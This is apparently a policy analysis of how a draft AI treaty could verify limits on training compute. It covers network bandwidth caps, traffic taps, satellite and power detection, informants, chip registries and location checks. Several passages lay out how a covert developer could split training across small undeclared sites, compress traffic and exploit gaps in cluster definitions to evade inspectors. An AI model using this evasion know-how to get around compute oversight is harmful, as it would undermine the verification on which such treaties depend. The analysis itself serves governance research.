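Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compared training and serving for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per number. In ordinary training, each node (here, a group of chips that holds one copy of the model) sends and receives that much at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is:

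2 × 1.34 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

When serving users, a chip processes at most about 10,000 tokens per second, and each token takes two bytes. For a node of 72 chips, that comes to:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

Rounded to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, the two figures differ by a factor of 100,000. The gap narrows because low-communication training reduces the first figure and ordinary business practice raises the second. If the nodes exchanged updates every 100 steps using Covenant-72B's compression, training traffic would fall 7,300-fold, to about 37 megabytes per second.

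Serving a model produces more traffic than the tokens alone because commercial services usually send each token in a message with labels and formatting. Cankaya estimates the total at about 250 bytes per token in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. By that estimate, 256 chips serving one of DeepSeek's models would send 96 megabytes per second, or 27 for every 72 chips.

| Use of a 72-chip node | Megabytes per second |
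|---|---|
| Training, full gradients at every step | 270,000 |
| Training, compressed updates every 100 steps | 37 |
| Serving, tokens sent with standard formatting | 27 |
| Serving, bare tokens | 1.4 |

A cap that allowed standard formatting would barely slow low-communication training. A treaty could require operators to add the formatting outside the capped connection, so only bare tokens cross it. Training would then need about 26 times as much traffic as serving, still a useful difference, but far smaller than 100,000-fold. These figures are rough, partly because the two serving estimates assume different token rates.

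### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested network limits on real hardware. They connected two servers, each with two of NVIDIA's older A100 chips, over a 100-gigabit link. Monitoring software on each server measured the traffic and raised an alert if it stayed above 1 megabyte per second or if the total over an hour was large.

Ordinary training of a model with eight billion parameters sent about 2 gigabytes per second between the servers. A smaller mixture-of-experts model produced similar traffic. Answering text requests with a 70-billion-parameter model took only about 10 kilobytes per second, or 200,000 times less. Image generation came much closer to the alert level, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second with one request every two seconds, so a cap designed for text might block a busy image service. Video generation needed less communication than image generation because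 the chips spent longer computing each result.

The researchers then trained the eight-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Traffic that had been steady now came after long pauses, in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitor flagged.

DiLoCo's traffic would average about 20 times the monitor's alert level. At 2 gigabytes per second, the ordinary run would have taken about 80 minutes to send 10 terabytes, and DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes spread over the same time comes to 20 megabytes per second. However, the team tested only basic DiLoCo, without compression, and compression like Covenant-72B's would bring the average below the alert level. Faster chips would raise it again because they would complete more steps per second, so a test on four old chips isn't enough to determine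 where the limit should be.

The monitor ran on the site owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivial to fool. It also took readings too rarely to detect short bursts of traffic reliably, although a hard cap on bandwidth wouldn't have that problem. However, they think engineers could install simple monitors and limiters within a few person-weeks.

They leave open whether network limits would stop LoRA or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning looks especially hard to stop, since most of its computation goes into generating text, which the limits are designed to allow.

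### Training inside a single pod

A network cap has no effect on a run that fits inside one pod. A pod of 128 H100s is eight times the size of the largest undeclared cluster. On the drafters' assumptions, it would therefore reach the draft treaty's training limit in 91 days instead of two years, and the post-training limit in nine days. It would also have plenty of memory for the model size best suited to such a run. Pods this large are therefore incompatible with the draft's thresholds unless inspectors can check what each pod is doing in another way.

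Smaller pods would slow such a training run but make serving models less efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that about ten chips could hold some of the best models, but that efficiency might keep improving up to around 128 chips. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek has used groups of 18 servers, or 144 chips, to generate text.

Network limits are better suited to a treaty that lets companies keep today's models but forbids larger ones. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, has this goal. Each pod would be a rack of 72 chips, large enough to serve a model with six trillion parameters, Lucid's estimate of Claude Fable's size. The cap would be 1 gigabit per second, 1,000 times what Scher and Thiergart suggested, to leave room for images and formatting. A router would also assign users' requests to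 pods at random, making it hard for pods to pass intermediate results to each other.

Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times larger than Fable under these restrictions would take at least 350 times the usual chip-hours. Much of the penalty comes from memory, since one copy of the model in training would fill 36 to 71 pods. A model twice Fable's size would face a smaller penalty. The estimate does not cover training a model that fits in a single pod, or doing fine-tuning or reinforcement learning within a pod.

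The number is also uncertain because the company produced the underlying analysis with an AI research tool, and at the time of the brief nobody had built the system or tried to defeat it. Operators would have to move web searches, code execution and other tools outside the pods, which Lucid considers the greatest burden on developers.

### What could network taps add?

A network tap copies the traffic on a connection so that a verifier can check its content as well as its volume. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists taps among six largely independent ways to check compliance. Operators could fit taps to existing hardware, though the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around the chips.

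In Cankaya's design, a network tap records the time of each message and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the message. The verifier keeps the hashes but doesn't receive the operator's confidential data, because the messages stay with the operator. Later, the verifier selects some hashes, and the operator must supply the matching messages to a secure computing cluster, which can rerun the declared model on the recorded input and check whether it produces the recorded output. An operator secretly training a model would have to explain traffic that didn't match any declared activity.

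*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* says this method can also identify which model a site is running. A volume limit can't do that, so it would do little to enforce a rule allowing only approved models. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that broad measures, such as the share of computing power used for training, reveal too little to rule out covert development.

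Rerunning a model on the same input can produce slightly different results if the chips or software settings differ. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces these differences to rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce exactly. A verifier who reproduces this rounding could treat even a small mismatch as a reason to investigate.

The operator also has to trust that the tap isn't leaking secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. Cankaya's earlier work describes one way to do this. The operator puts its own tap on the verifier's tap, so it can see everything the verifier's tap sends and recalculate the hashes to check them.

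#### Cost and blind spots

Cankaya estimates that tapping the connections where data enters and leaves a data center would add less than 0.01 percent to the center's cost, and that tapping the optical connections between its chips would add about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. Within a rack, chips often communicate over copper cables, which are much harder to tap, and manufacturers keep increasing the number of chips they connect this way.

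Some of Google's pods have more than 9,000 chips. If taps covered only the connections between pods, a company could complete a frontier training run inside one pod without any of the traffic between its chips crossing a tap. Verifiers would then have to rely on taps that record what enters and leaves the site and what the chips read from storage.

#### What has anyone built?

Two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have prototyped physical taps, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Amodo has also prototyped a device that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of whether ordinary hardware could calculate hashes fast enough for a 400-gigabit connection. With the faster hashing methods, a 32-core server kept up when packets were at least 1,500 bytes long but fell behind on the smallest packets. A network card's built-in encryption hardware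 reached only 162 gigabits per second. One server for every connection would take up a lot of space, so the company plans to test smaller programmable chips.

The rest of the system is less advanced. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes a progress report by Amodo. The report found significant progress on the algorithms but rated secure tap installation, protection for the servers that rerun models, and physical audits as "not on track". Nobody had started attacking the rerunning system to find its weaknesses.

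*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about data-center computations, but could after five years of serious effort. It assumed that training across several sites would become almost as efficient as training at one, and concluded that small data centers would need verification too. Even then, inspectors could install bandwidth caps and network taps only at sites they knew about.

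## What could inspectors and intelligence services still detect?

Inspectors need a reason to visit an undeclared site. Satellite images and electricity records can provide one for a large data center. A run split among small sites has no single large building with heavy power draw and waste heat, so authorities would have to find it by tracing purchases and the people involved.

In their notes to the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate how hard clusters of different sizes would be to find. The table adds how long each cluster would take to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, on the drafters' assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) allow about one kilowatt of power per chip in *How to Catch a GPU*.

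| H100-equivalents | Can authorities find it? | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 100 MW | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | 10 MW | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1 MW | 12 days |
| 100 | Hard below this size | 100 kW | 117 days |
| 16 | Probably hard | 16 kW | 2 years |

The treaty therefore has a detection problem even if nobody splits a run. One hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would break the limit in 12 days, and the drafters don't know whether anyone would find it. The treaty's 120-day deadline for declaring clusters also conflicts with an appendix, in which the drafters expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to last until the second year.

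### Satellites and power records

Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data center from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but need cooling towers or large water-cooled plants. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

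Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can detect on one public project, Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in images. The program identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a deliberately concealed site would be harder to find at any size.

Electricity records are also better for finding large data centers than small ones. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, to make sure none has become a data center. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers draw more than 100 kilowatts, and so do many ordinary businesses.

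The smaller runs that Rahman simulated would be below these limits even in one building. The run at the draft treaty's limit uses 32 chips and would draw about 32 kilowatts, and the run at the EU threshold would draw about half a megawatt. Splitting a run across sites helps hide it from satellites only when the run is much larger, such as the one at California's threshold, which would need about 75 megawatts. For the smaller runs, the main advantage of splitting is legal, because each site is small enough to go undeclared and its chips are therefore not evidence of a violation.

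*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets inspectors the goal of verifying that "not many" advanced chips are in use at undeclared locations. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 32 undeclared chips would be too many. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips, so inspectors would be looking for about one chip in 630,000.

### Does splitting a run increase the risk of discovery?

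A training run split across many sites needs more premises, deliveries and maintenance visits than a run at one site. MIRI argued in April 2026 that a covert network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that nobody could guarantee that every technician who visited them would stay silent. Rahman's paper, published the following month, doesn't support that number. Its largest simulated run uses about 4,700 sites, and its run at the draft treaty's limit uses two.

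An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose each site has a 1 percent chance of exposure per year, independent of the others. If N sites operate for T years, the chance that authorities find at least one is:

1 − 0.99^(N × T)

The table also gives the result for a yearly chance of 0.1 percent. The three larger networks are about the size of Rahman's simulated runs at the EU threshold, the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, and California's threshold.

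| Sites | 1% a year, after one year | 1% a year, after two years | 0.1% a year, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 34 | 29% | 50% | 7% |
| 600 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 70% |
| 4,700 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

On these numbers, a network of thousands of sites would almost certainly have at least one exposed, while a network of two would probably escape notice. The result for 34 sites depends almost entirely on the yearly chance of exposure, which nobody knows.

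Rahman describes a trade-off in which a long run gives informants and intelligence services more time to detect it, but a fast run needs more sites. These effects cancel in the formula, because half as many sites operating for twice as long gives the same N × T. In practice, the fast run is slightly more exposed, because splitting the work among more sites wastes more computation.

The sites' chances of exposure would be linked because they would share managers, suppliers and security rules. One defector might reveal every site, and good security would protect them all. This makes the outcome less certain than the table suggests. Suppose inspectors think each site's yearly chance of exposure is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent. With 600 sites, the chance of finding at least one within a year is 99.8 percent in the first case and 6 percent in the second, or 53 percent overall.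 Inspectors who used only the average rate of about 0.5 percent would greatly overestimate this chance, at 95 percent.

Finding one site might not expose the others. MIRI acknowledges the owner could deny doing anything prohibited. The run might also continue without the lost site, as Google's did in tests of Decoupled DiLoCo. Rahman nevertheless thinks evidence from one site could expose the whole network, and recommends that authorities inspect all suspected sites together. Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as very weak against both private developers and states.

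### Informants

Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private developers but weak against states, because one country's program can't easily reach people working on another country's secret project. These ratings are Rahman's judgments and don't come from the simulator.

The usual model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three people who reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the informants received $83 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by the time Rahman wrote, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman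 proposes a parallel program for illegal training runs.

Offering informants a share of the penalty doesn't work when the violator is a government that nobody can fine. The draft treaty instead offers informants and their families asylum and safe passage, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. Scher and colleagues left out cash rewards, which governments might see as paying their citizens to betray them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also recommends extending asylum to informants' families.

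Some potential informants would know too little to be useful. A technician who repairs chips at one small site may see nothing illegal, but a researcher who plans the training run would know its purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Intelligence services could plausibly keep track of many of them and notice when several stopped publishing or changed jobs. A government could prevent its researchers from contacting foreign inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview them in person.

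These interviews would work best against a program that needed leading experts. A team using published methods might not need such experts, since Covenant AI and Prime Intellect have described their systems in detail. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests looking first for people and organizations likely to break the rules, as intelligence agencies have done with secret weapons programs. It predicts that AI research will be harder to find than those programs were, because its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips.

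### Purchases and payments

Rahman thinks financial records are very well suited to finding split runs, because private companies in market economies can't easily hide hardware purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Dividing the purchases into smaller ones might not hide them, since investigators already look for people who divide bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare them with customs data. If a country's chip imports suddenly rose above what its declared sites need, that would suggest some chips were going elsewhere.

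Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from chip and server manufacturers. They rate these records as very useful to international inspectors even for clusters of 16 chips, where they expect satellites and electricity data to be no help. Baker and colleagues say that data centers also contain many other specialized components, whose suppliers could help reveal a hidden site.

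Purchase records would reveal much less about the smallest prohibited run, because its $1.6 million of hardware would be an ordinary purchase for many companies and universities. Some chips are also missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips have a known owner, and they expect that investigators could trace all but around a million of the rest. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Rahman's largest simulated run would need only about 75,000 H100-equivalents. But the missing chips probably belong to many owners, so a government would have to gather them, which would create new evidence.

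Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified sites holding only about 15 percent of the world's chips, although it limited its search to large facilities. If the treaty's tracking system covered all newly made chips, investigators would have to search only for those that existed when the treaty took effect.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a site that a country suspects of breaking a treaty. Rahman rates these inspections as moderately effective against both private developers and states. For states, that rating seems too high under the draft treaty, because an inspection requires credible information and the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. MIRI's April post says the two countries could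 also conduct random inspections, but the draft's rules for challenge inspections don't provide for that.

Once the council approves an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to remove chips but would not preserve the data on them. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If each covered one site, visiting 600 sites would take 30 years, so inspectors would need good intelligence about where to go.

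As a precedent, Rahman cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and says the two countries inspected each other's facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Rahman's source, Wasil and colleagues, say only that the treaty provided for 18 inspections a year. Each side could conduct at most that many, with ten at sites with deployed weapons systems and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had conducted 14 of that year's inspections and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

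The dates are also wrong. New START inspections took place for about nine of the treaty's 15 years. The United States and Russia suspended them in March 2020 because of COVID-19, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* reports, and never resumed them. Russia barred inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

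New START is also a poor precedent for finding hidden sites, because its inspectors visited known military facilities to check what the other side had declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled their rules, is a closer match because any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, although investigators confirmed several chemical attacks during that time, notably in Syria.

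The period after New START inspections stopped may be a better guide to a treaty without reliable access. The United States still had satellites and other intelligence, and it saw no sign that Russia had greatly exceeded the treaty's limits. But NTI's *The End of New START* explains that without inspections, the United States could not confirm that Russia was obeying the warhead limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a US assessment that Russia may have exceeded that limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024. If intelligence services can't confirm or rule out a small violation involving nuclear missiles, they may well miss a few dozen chips. The Federation of American Scientists also considers it implausible that the United States, Russia and China will let each other's inspectors in anytime soon.

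### Few owners and scarce chips

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, are more optimistic. In a 2025 Transformer article, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already record how much computing power each customer rents, and they could share those records to identify a customer who split a training run among several providers. Heim and Pilz also think chips and suitable sites are too scarce for anyone to build large data centers in secret. They expect that even if each site were small enough to escape notice, connecting the sites would require large, visible fiber-optic projects.

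This argument is strong for private companies training at the frontier, where a run needs tens of thousands of chips or more. It is weaker at 10²⁴ FLOP, because far more than a dozen organizations own 32 chips. The expectation about fiber also now looks wrong, since Covenant AI trained its 72-billion-parameter model over existing connections. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning might need less communication and make hidden training easier, and INTELLECT-2 supports that concern.

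The argument also depends on the government wanting to find the run. A state hiding its own program could order its cloud companies to withhold their records and its police to ignore the sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might deliberately undermine the search for chips on its own territory. Its rivals would then need evidence from sources that the state does not control, such as satellite images, foreign suppliers' records, defectors and spies.

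The United States and China would have unequal access to that evidence. NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies are American, so the US government could check many of China's purchases against their records, though not its purchases of Huawei's Chinese-made chips. China would have to trust records from companies under American jurisdiction. The draft treaty gives both countries everything the treaty body learns and lets each run its own verification effort, but neither provision would give China an independent record of chips sold within the United States. China could get a partial check from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips. TSMC's production figures would help both countries estimate how many chips exist, but would not show where a government has put them.

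## Which treaty rules would make splitting a run harder?

The draft agreement already forbids developers to split a large run among undeclared sites, but an inspector who finds one of those sites may see nothing illegal. The most helpful rules would therefore make a split run more expensive or create evidence that investigators can check.

### What counts as one cluster?

Scher and colleagues treat chips as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". A cluster with more combined speed or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared site.

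| Test | What an inspector must establish | Does it cover small sites training together over the internet? |
|---|---|---|
| Same place | How many chips are there | No |
| Links above 25 Gb/s in total | How fast the connections are | Only if there are very many sites |
| Working together | What the chips compute, and with which other sites | Yes |

The first test is the easiest to apply because it only requires counting. The draft doesn't define "co-located", but one of its examples is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s. The test doesn't require the servers to be connected, so three university research groups sharing a building, with one server each, might have to declare them. Two such servers have exactly 16 chips and would stay below the limit.

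The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second for the second test because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. Low-communication training has made this figure much less useful. Google trained a model across four regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and Rahman's simulated sites had 100 megabits per second each. If the rule adds up the connections of all the sites, 34 such sites would total 3.4 gigabits per second, and it would take more than 250 to exceed 25 gigabits per second.

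The third test has no minimum speed, so it already forbids split training. Two undeclared sites with 16 H100s each become one illegal cluster of 32 as soon as they start training a model together. Inspectors wouldn't have to wait until the run passed 10²⁴ FLOP, or prove that it ever would.

Investigators would still have to prove that the two sites were working together. MIRI concedes in its April post that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". An undeclared site may legally run existing models or train small ones, so busy chips aren't evidence that it is part of a larger run. Internet traffic is unlikely to provide that proof either. Rahman notes that most of it is encrypted, so investigators can see only its volume and destination. The volume may not stand out, because even simulated runs above 10²⁵ FLOP needed less than 40 megabits per second at each site, while the average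 American household can upload at 57.

The draft lists five examples of covered clusters, one of which is simply "every supercomputer". The table applies the limits of 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 gigabytes to the other four, using Rahman's figures for the hardware:

| Example in the draft | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building | 24 | 1,920 | Both |
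| Pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips | 30 | 1,024 | Speed only |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips | 164 | 13,824 | Both |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 233 | 49,152 | Both |

All of these are easy cases, with the chips in one machine or building. The draft gives no example of chips in different places, where inspectors would most need guidance.

### Duties not to break up or hide chips

Article V of the draft forbids countries from breaking up, hiding or reassigning chips so that a set no longer counts as a covered cluster. Smaller sets may stay undeclared only if nobody combines them into a covered cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring or uses them for prohibited training. If a country spreads its declared chips across too many facilities to monitor, the treaty body can order it to use fewer facilities.

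These duties make some violations easier to prove. Suppose a company bought 64 H100s before the treaty and later has four separate groups of 16. Investigators with the sales records could ask why the company divided its chips, and they wouldn't need evidence that the four groups had ever trained a model together.

The draft also requires records that would help them. Each country must submit a register of its covered clusters, with locations, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It must announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working until the treaty body certifies their destruction, so an owner can't remove chips from the register just by reporting them broken.

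The duties are weaker for chips that were never part of a covered cluster. Countries need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of these chips and to detect new clusters. Scher and colleagues considered compulsory registration of every chip as powerful as an H100 but left it out, partly because they expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once countries have cataloged their clusters. That is a risky assumption when 32 chips are enough to break the treaty's main limit. The duties also fall on governments, so a state with a secret program would be responsible for policing itself.

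### The memory limit

Until April 2026, the draft limited only a cluster's speed. The 2023 US executive order also used only speed in its reporting rule for clusters, which started at about 6,000 times the draft's limit. But chips of equal speed can have very different amounts of memory. In Rahman's comparison, a site just below 16 H100-equivalents could have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s.

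A memory limit restricts model size because each site must hold a full replica unless several sites share one. Rahman estimates that a site could hold a model with up to about 240 billion parameters under the old definition. The amended definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which lowers the maximum to about 91 billion. A developer who wants to use much more computation must then either over-train a small model or split each replica across several sites, and both waste computation.

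Both MIRI's post and Rahman's paper say that the amendment would force a developer to use about five times as many sites. The post says that the cost of secretly training "frontier-scale" models would nearly double, while the paper, published a month later, says that a run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 50 percent more. The two estimates may refer to runs of different sizes. By the paper's estimate, the hardware cost of the 10²⁵ FLOP run would rise from about $31 million to $46 million, which many companies and almost any state could still afford.

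The extra sites may be the greater obstacle. Five times as many sites would mean 170 instead of 34. If each had a 1 percent chance of exposure per year, as in the invented example above, the chance that authorities find at least one within a year would rise from 29 to 82 percent. However, each site would hold less than a third as much hardware by value, because the total cost would be only 1.5 times as high. Smaller sites are probably harder to find, so the actual increase would be smaller.

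The amendment also does not affect the cheapest run that breaks the treaty. In Rahman's simulation, this $1.6 million run above 10²⁴ FLOP already uses sites with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which the new definition allows, and 91 billion parameters is about the best size for that run anyway. The two largest simulated runs also comply with the memory limit. Only the four intermediate runs, from the scale of DeepSeek-V3 to that of Llama 3.1 405B, would have to change. MIRI's statement that the amendment "closes the distributed training loophole" is therefore too strong, especially at the draft's own limit.

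The new rule would affect few people. Rahman lists workstations with four to eight chips, standard eight-chip servers with 640 gigabytes and rendering farms as examples of equipment below the limit. But the drafters haven't yet updated the whole text. Article V still describes an undeclared set as one with "capacity less than 16 H100-equivalents", and an appendix repeats the old definition. Neither mentions memory. Unless negotiators correct this, an owner could argue that a slow cluster with a lot of memory is exempt.

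### Counting chips instead of sites

A cluster threshold is vulnerable to splitting because it depends on how owners arrange their chips, whereas a rule that tracks every chip would apply to any arrangement. Rahman adds that a split run wastes computation and so needs more chips in total, which makes it easier to detect with a system that counts chips.

The smaller the covert run a treaty aims to prevent, the more complete its chip count must be. If authorities accounted for 99.9 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, about 20,000 would be missing. That is too few for Rahman's largest run, which needs the equivalent of 75,000 H100s, but enough for some 600 runs of 32 chips each. So counting chips could make a covert run at 10²⁶ FLOP very difficult but do little to prevent one at 10²⁴.

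| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it misses among chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Production monitoring | Proposed; manufacturers have their own sales records | All of them, except through old records |
| Registry of owners | Proposed | Chips that owners don't report |
| Location verification | Demonstrated, not yet required | Chips without suitable software or firmware |
| Time-limited licenses | Proposed | Nearly all of them |

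#### Production monitoring and registries

The draft would have inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared cluster. Monitoring would start when manufacturers make the processor and its memory, and continue through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. Factories that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's Executive Council could also limit total production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

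Scher and colleagues think this is practical because so few companies are involved. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's growing domestic industry is an exception, and inspectors would need access to its factories too.

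A registry would extend the count to older chips by requiring owners to report what they have, sell and scrap. Rahman rates a registry combined with location verification as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states, with little burden on everyone else. The weaker rating for states seems right, since a government could leave its own chips off the list.

#### Checking where a chip is

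Location verification uses the time a signal takes to reach a chip and return. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip replies with an answer that only it can produce, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so:

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Reply times could show that a chip has left the country where its owner registered it. They can't show how many chips are in one building, because each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance.

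Rahman goes further and says that location verification "would preclude distributed training" if enough chips had it, since authorities could find the sites and would notice if many chips stopped responding. That is plausible for a run with tens of thousands of chips but not for one with 32, because chips also stop responding when they fail. At Meta's reported failure rate, 20.2 million chips would have about 400 hardware failures an hour, though many would be temporary.

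Delay-based checks on chips are close to use. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations on NVIDIA's H100s. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, could make such checks common. The industry's trade association has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

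A House committee approved the bill in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Senator Banks' office, reported that senators would add it to their annual defense bill. Congress was still considering the chip bill in mid-November.

Even if it passes, the act will cover only part of what a treaty needs. It applies to chips that are exported or transferred within a foreign country, but not to chips that stay in the United States. It also doesn't require location signals, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists regular audits and company certifications as alternatives. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to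 impose the requirement. Rehman also criticizes the word "periodic" in the rule on audits, because owners who can predict a visit can remove chips beforehand.

#### Licenses that expire

A stronger measure would be chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licenses. A chip that disappeared from the registry would then work only until its license expired. Scher and colleagues also suggest locks that need approval from several countries, so that a country that left the treaty could no longer use its chips.

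The Chip Security Act won't create such licenses. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. In this bill, at least, American lawmakers have ruled out requiring a control that a strict treaty might need.

Forecasts for adding these controls to existing chips differ. Rahman says that engineers can't retrofit chips unless they already have certain firmware, which leaves a gap for as long as today's hardware remains useful. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take one or two years once authorities are tracking the chips, and cite an estimate of about four years for new, securely monitored chips. They also acknowledge that owners could refuse a firmware update and a state could probably defeat the security of current chips. Old chips would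 still be useful to a covert developer because one run can combine different kinds of hardware.

### Would stricter limits help?

#### A lower cluster threshold

Scher and colleagues say the limit of 16 H100-equivalents may have to fall, for example to 8. In an emergency, the head of the treaty body could lower it immediately and keep it lowered for up to 30 days without the Executive Council's approval.

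Halving the limit would double the number of sites for a given run, so the cheapest run above 10²⁴ FLOP would need four instead of two. Halving the memory limit as well would be more useful, because a site could then hold a model with only about 45 billion parameters, half the best size for that run. The developer would have to train it on four times the recommended amount of text per parameter, which on Rahman's scale wastes roughly a quarter of the computation. Unlike the April amendment, a lower threshold would therefore make the cheapest run harder, but it wouldn't prevent it.

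Lowering the limit would add more to the burden on science than to the protection. A laboratory could still keep one standard server of eight H100s without declaring it, but would have to declare two. Eight of the newer B200 chips already exceed the present limit. Owners could keep their chips in a declared facility and use them remotely, which the drafters consider a modest burden because many researchers already rent computing power that way. Inspectors would also have to find smaller clusters, and the drafters already doubt that they can find clusters of 16 chips.

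#### Slower internet connections

Rahman's simulations show that slower connections would make split training much more expensive. These are the costs of a run at 10²⁵ FLOP under the old cluster definition, without the memory limit:

| Connection at each site | Hardware cost | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | $13 million | 16 |
| 300 megabits per second | $19 million | 23 |
| 100 megabits per second | $31 million | 34 |
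| 30 megabits per second | $119 million | 168 |
| 10 megabits per second | $2.8 billion | 3,082 |

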